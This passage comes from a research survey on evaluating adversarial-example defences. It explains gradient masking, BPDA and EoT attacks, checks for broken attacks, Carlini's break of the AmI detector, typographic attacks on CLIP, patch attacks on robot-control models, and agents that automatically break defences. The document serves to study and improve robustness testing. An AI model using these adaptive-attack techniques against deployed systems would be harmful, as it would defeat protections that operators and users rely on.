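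The settings made this outcome very likely. Elimadi set the attack size to a tenth of the average input's L2 norm, which depends mostly on the strong features. This made it roughly 1 or more, at least five times a weak feature's largest possible value, so an attack could easily overwhelm any weak feature. Repeating the experiment with attacks smaller than 0.2 would show whether adversarial training still discards weak features that an attack cannot completely erase.

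## What does an interpretable attack add when a defence is assessed?

An attack on a defended network can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is broken, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. DI-AA had no limit on perturbation size, so its failure on 91% of the digits against an adversarially trained MNIST network was clearly due to a weakness in the attack. Failure under a small limit doesn't support the same conclusion, because there may be no successful perturbation within that limit.

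An interpretable attack could help assessors see why an attack failed or find a mechanism that defenders can repair.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker but small perturbations can still succeed. Suppose the four-pixel classifier is defended by rounding each pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying. A tiny change to a pixel then has no effect, so the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient never changes the image, and the classifier seems robust at every budget. But darkening all four pixels by 0.16 changes the label from A to B. Rounding has only raised the smallest successful L∞ change from 0.11 to just over 0.15.

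The attacker can get around this by keeping the rounding when computing the output and ignoring it when computing the gradient. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), recovers the original gradient, so the attack works again.

If a defence adds randomness, the attacker can instead average many gradient measurements, a method called expectation over transformation (EoT). Suppose the randomness makes each pixel's measured gradient vary with a standard deviation five times the size of the true gradient. A single measurement then has the correct sign only 58% of the time, and a step that follows the signs has on average 16% of its full effect. With an average of 100 measurements, the signs are correct 98% of the time and the step has on average 95% of its full effect.

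Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, using adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Adaptive attacks can still miss a defence's weaknesses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 more defences whose developers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks.

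### Six signs that an attack is broken

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six automatic checks, each with a repair.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at random points very close to the image | Use EoT |
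| Silent success | The attack found an error but returned a later image that the network classifies correctly | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss is still improving in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools a simplified copy of the model but not the complete defence | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no size limit | Change the loss |

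They applied the checks to seven defences whose published evaluations were flawed or open to doubt, using 100 images for each. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR models and 0.5 for MNIST models. The table compares robust accuracy under the original attack, APGD with each of two losses, and the repaired attack.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
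|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Some of the repairs were simple. The original evaluation of the ensemble diversity defence used only ten steps of PGD, and taking 100 steps lowered robust accuracy from 48% to zero. The attack on the "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" detector had used raw gradients that were too small to move the image, so Pintor and colleagues normalised them and doubled the number of steps. DI-AA also uses raw gradients, and its failure on MNIST is the kind the last indicator detects.

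Other repairs required knowledge of the defence. The original attack on JPEG compression targeted the network without the compression step, so it worked only if its perturbations survived compression. The repaired attack included the compression and used BPDA to supply the missing gradient. For k-winners-take-all, which has a very noisy loss, the repair averaged over 2,000 random samples. The indicators still detected problems afterwards, so the remaining 9% may also be an overestimate.

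The two APGD columns show why no single standard attack is enough. The DLR loss worked against defensive distillation, where cross-entropy failed, but the "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" detector still appeared 68% robust to it.

The checks raised no alarm for two models with sound evaluations, an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 48%. But Pintor and colleagues warn that passing every check doesn't rule out a stronger attack. An alarm can also be hard to interpret. On six more recent defended models, an APGD attack without a size limit failed on two to ten of the ten images tested. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable, but an attack that gets stuck far from an image may still work well within 8/255 of it.

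### Does a readable perturbation help to explain a failure?

The six indicators use the loss, the gradients and the images that the attack tried, and none of them depends on what the perturbation looks like. A person can use them to tell that an attack stopped too early without knowing any of the features that the network uses.

An interpretable perturbation may suggest why an attack succeeded, but it doesn't show why an attack failed. If a failed perturbation is concentrated on a dog's ear, for example, an evaluator still can't tell whether the ear was a bad target, the gradient was zero or the attack needed more steps.

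An interpretable attack can expose a broken unrestricted attack by outperforming it, since a sound unrestricted attack should do at least as well as one confined to a few readable pixels. An attack on randomly chosen pixels could reveal the same fault, so the check doesn't depend on readability.

Attacks that people can predict are more useful for assessing a defence. In Stevinson and colleagues' linear networks, a formula gives the best L2 perturbation, so anyone can measure how far a search falls short of it. Deep networks have no such formula, but an evaluator could add a masking component to a small network whose best attack is known and check whether the planned attack still finds that best attack.

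### AmI: a detector built on readable neurons

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) builds a defence on the idea that correct predictions rely on features people can recognise, while adversarial ones don't. Its detector, AmI, protects a face-recognition network by finding the neurons that respond to features such as eyes and noses.

To find the neurons for noses, AmI replaces the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and keeps the neurons whose activations change by more than the median for their layer. It then pastes the original nose onto other faces and keeps the neurons whose activations hardly change. The neurons that pass both tests are the "witnesses" for the nose. AmI chooses them by majority vote over ten photographs, then makes a copy of the network that strengthens the witnesses for all the features and weakens the other neurons. If the original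 and the copy disagree about who is in a photograph, AmI flags it as adversarial.

Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected 94% of adversarial images across seven attacks and wrongly flagged 9.91% of clean ones. Feature squeezing, a detector that reduces an image's colour depth and smooths it, detected 55% and wrongly flagged 23.3%.

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, broke AmI with an attack that generated images without using the defence. The attack picked a wrong identity at random and made an image that the original network confidently assigned to that identity. It succeeded if the strengthened copy gave the same identity, and otherwise was repeated with another one. It eventually succeeded on every image, with a median of 25 attempts, reducing AmI's detection rate to 0%, below its false-alarm rate.

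This result is compatible with a high detection rate for single attempts. If every attempt has the same chance of getting past the detector, a median of 25 attempts means that chance is about 2.7%. AmI would then catch about 97% of attempts and still fail on every image, because an attacker with a copy of the system can keep trying in private.

Tao and colleagues had not stated which perturbations AmI was meant to resist. They told Carlini privately that the L∞ limit was 0.01, about a third of the usual one, and the attack stayed within it.

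#### Can retuning rescue AmI?

Two later papers by another group partly defend AmI. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, and Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, trace much of its performance to a setting called $\beta$. AmI's code multiplies each witness neuron's activation by

$$2.15 - e^{-z/\beta}$$

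where $z$ measures how far the activation is above the minimum, in standard deviations. For a neuron with $z = 3$, the default $\beta$ of 60 gives a factor of 1.20, while a $\beta$ of 5 gives 1.60. A smaller $\beta$ therefore changes the copy more and makes it more likely to disagree with the original.

Ma and colleagues could not reproduce the published detection rates with the default setting. To match them exactly, they had to choose a different $\beta$ for almost every attack.

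| Attack | Published detection rate | With $\beta = 60$ | $\beta$ that reproduces the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first version | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next version | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first version | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next version | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Basic iterative method | 90% | 61% | 14 |

This is a serious problem in practice because a defender doesn't know which attack is coming and can't choose $\beta$ to suit it.

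Ma and colleagues also argue that Carlini's evaluation was too narrow, because it counted only the adversarial images that AmI missed. When they set $\beta$ to 5, AmI detected the images that had previously fooled it. In the larger test by Ma and Ye, it flagged all 1,320 attacked images that fooled the original network, but also 4,948 of the 5,385 (92%) that the network still classified correctly. Ma and Ye count the latter as false alarms. Because these were failed attacks, the false-alarm rate on clean photographs could be different. But AmI flagged 93% of all the attacked images, so the test does not show that it can distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

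Both papers tested the retuned detector with Carlini's attack, which ignores AmI. An adaptive attack would search for an image that both networks assign to the same wrong person. Carlini expected such an attack to be much more efficient, and retuning $\beta$ doesn't prevent it. Knowing that a neuron responds to noses may help a person understand the network, but the neuron's activation still depends on pixels that the attacker controls.

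### Readable attacks and false robustness

In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a classifier that combines predictions from several of its layers and processes each image at several resolutions. Attacks on it produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, which seemed to show that the defence was sound.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) explains why this seemed convincing. Readable changes suggested that the attack could follow the gradients successfully, at least when it made large changes, so gradient masking seemed unlikely. They also suggested that the classifier relied on perceptually aligned features, as adversarially trained networks often do. The defence had also achieved high but plausible robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

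The re-evaluation found that the original tests were affected by gradient masking after all and that the defence was much less robust to worst-case perturbations than those tests had suggested. It still describes the method as an interesting way to make informative visualisations and edit images.

The earlier example with noisy gradients shows how readable attacks and masking can occur together. An attack that achieves only 16% of its possible effect will often fail within a budget of 8/255, but with about six times that budget it can match the effect of an accurate attack within the original budget. The errors in individual pixels partly cancel out when a person views the whole image, so the larger perturbation may look like the target class. That resemblance would show that the gradients contain useful information on average, but not that the attack has found the best small perturbation.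 This holds even if the re-evaluation did not find this exact mechanism, because success with large changes never proves that the attack searched well among small ones.

Attacks on ME-Net, an earlier defence, also produced interpretable perturbations, but adaptive attacks showed that its robustness on CIFAR-10 was low. An interpretable perturbation should therefore not replace any of the six checks.

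### Does knowing the mechanism help to repair a model?

If researchers know which internal features an attack uses, they can try to switch those features off. Several recent defences do this, but their developers tested them on existing attacks, not on attacks designed to defeat them.

#### Written words in CLIP

Joseph and colleagues looked for the features that make CLIP vulnerable to typographic attacks. They compared its activations on ImageNet photographs with and without added words and selected the features that were more active when words were present. They then added features with similar directions, for a total of 495 out of 49,152 features.

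Suppressing these features raised CLIP's accuracy on three sets of typographic attacks from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.7 percentage points. An existing defence called Defense-Prefix, which learns an extra input for the text side of CLIP, reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the same sets without analysing CLIP's visual features. Knowing the features was therefore enough to build a useful defence but not necessary. Combined, the two methods reached 88% on the last set.

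These were fixed sets of attacked images. An adaptive attacker would search for fonts, colours and positions that keep a word readable to CLIP while barely activating the 495 features. Joseph and colleagues did not report a test against such an attacker.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, repaired connections between components instead of individual features. They looked for a circuit, a small set of connections enough to reproduce a particular behaviour. To find the circuit behind a typographic attack, they took a photograph with a word on it and replaced the signal on one connection at a time with the signal from the same photograph without the word. They removed a connection from the circuit if replacing its signal had little effect on the relevant logit.

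They then estimated how the word changed the activations at each remaining component and subtracted that change when the model ran. The defence greatly reduced the attack success rate for all three styles of text.

| Text on the image | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 39.1% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 55.8% |
| Small | 39.4% | 1.6% | 57.1% | 55.7% |
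| Around the edge | 39.5% | 3.1% | 57.1% | 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues also tried random circuits of the same size, which did not have the same effect. This supports their claim to have found a pathway that the attack uses. But preventing the model from choosing the attacker's label doesn't always make it choose the right one. With large text, accuracy on attacked images rose from 34.7% to 50.0%, recovering about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the text.

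They used 13 attack words to find the circuits and did not report an attack that adapts to the repaired model. A word might still affect the output through other connections, especially since their method finds partly different circuits for the same class when run on different images.

#### Patches in front of robots

In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) moved from classifiers to models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. They found an internal feature that activates when an adversarial patch is visible. Their defence uses a linear detector to check for the patch and weakens the feature only when the detector detects one.

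The benefit was small. Each setting had 500 attempts at a task, with the patch visible only part of the time. In the best case, the success rate of the model π0.5 rose from 26.0% to 32.4%, or 32 more successes. In the other three settings, the gain was 5 to 12 successes. Weakening the feature all the time was much worse, and cut π0.5's success rate from 54.4% to 35.2% when there was no attack.

The defence helped more against a plain picture of a robot gripper, raising success from 4.4% to 33.6% when the picture appeared ten times. But Horiba and colleagues had trained a detector specifically for that picture. The detector trained on the original adversarial patch found only 6% of white patches and 2% of black ones.

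The evaluation did not include an adaptive attack, which could change the patch so that it disrupts the robot without alerting the linear detector. The defence failed even against the original patch when the patch stayed visible throughout. In that case, π0.5's success rate was 12.4% without the defence and 9.0% with it. The feature was a reliable sign of a patch, but weakening it did not undo the harm that a constant patch caused.

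#### Training with attribution maps

Attribution maps can also guide training, to encourage a network to rely on more meaningful features. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined adversarial training with several penalties on the network's attribution maps. One penalty pushes the map towards a greyscale copy of the image, an easily computed substitute for human annotations. It therefore treats bright areas as important, even when they are part of the background.

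The complete method had much higher robust accuracy than the methods it was compared with, but removing the greyscale penalty left robust accuracy the same or higher on six of the eight datasets. On one set of wildlife photographs, it rose from 55.3% to 62.4%. Removing only the adversarial training loss lowered robust accuracy on that set to 26.6%. Most of the robustness therefore came from adversarial training. The penalty also had a mixed effect on the explanations, since a measure of how much the highlighted regions mattered to the prediction was higher with the penalty on four datasets and lower on the other four.

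Chen and colleagues tested four existing attacks, including a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.02. They did not report results for AutoAttack or for an attack that adapts to the method. Ten-step attacks can give misleading results, as they did for the ensemble diversity defence.

*Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) uses LIME to flag features that seem irrelevant, unstable or too sensitive. LIME explains a prediction by hiding parts of the input and fitting a simple model to the results. The defence masks the flagged features and penalises the network's sensitivity to them. It also trains the network on examples made with the fast gradient sign method. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under that attack with a budget of 0.03 was 50.05%, compared with 21.95% for the baseline. Comparing the defence with the same adversarial training without LIME would show how much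 of this gain came from the explanations.

The tests used only the one-step fast gradient sign method and PGD, and one result suggests gradient masking. On images with artificial fog, when the budget tripled from 0.01 to 0.03, the trained network's accuracy under the one-step attack barely changed, from 57.69% to 57.48%. Under PGD, it fell from 34.31% to 2.01%. Larger budgets allow more damaging changes, so the flat result means the one-step attack was failing to find them. An adaptive attack, or at least AutoAttack, would be a more reliable test.

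### What role is left for human-readable attacks?

AI agents may soon do more of the work of adapting attacks to defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure whether agents can break adversarial-example defences on their own. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those taken from real research code. Agents have become far better at long programming tasks since these results came out in early 2025, so the 13% figure is a poor guide to what they can do now.

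An agent of this kind needs to find the code that blocks the gradient, write a substitute, run the attack and use the result to correct its next attempt, and none of these steps requires a readable perturbation. The six indicators suit this work because a program can calculate them. If agents become good at it, a person's ability to guess where a network is weak will matter less for measuring robust accuracy within a fixed budget.

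Human-readable attacks can still help people decide what to test outside that budget. An L∞ limit of 8/255 excludes changes such as a baseball pasted beside a whale or a word written across a photograph. An agent could search for such changes too, but someone has to decide which ones matter and whether the original label is still correct, which is easier when the change can be named.

A named change also lets evaluators test whether a repair is general. If CLIP makes mistakes because it treats written words as evidence of the objects they name, a repair should work for new words, fonts and handwriting. It should also leave CLIP able to recognise objects that normally carry writing, such as books and shop signs. Evaluators can base these tests on attacks on the original model, but the final test should let the attacker see the repaired model and search for words that still fool it.
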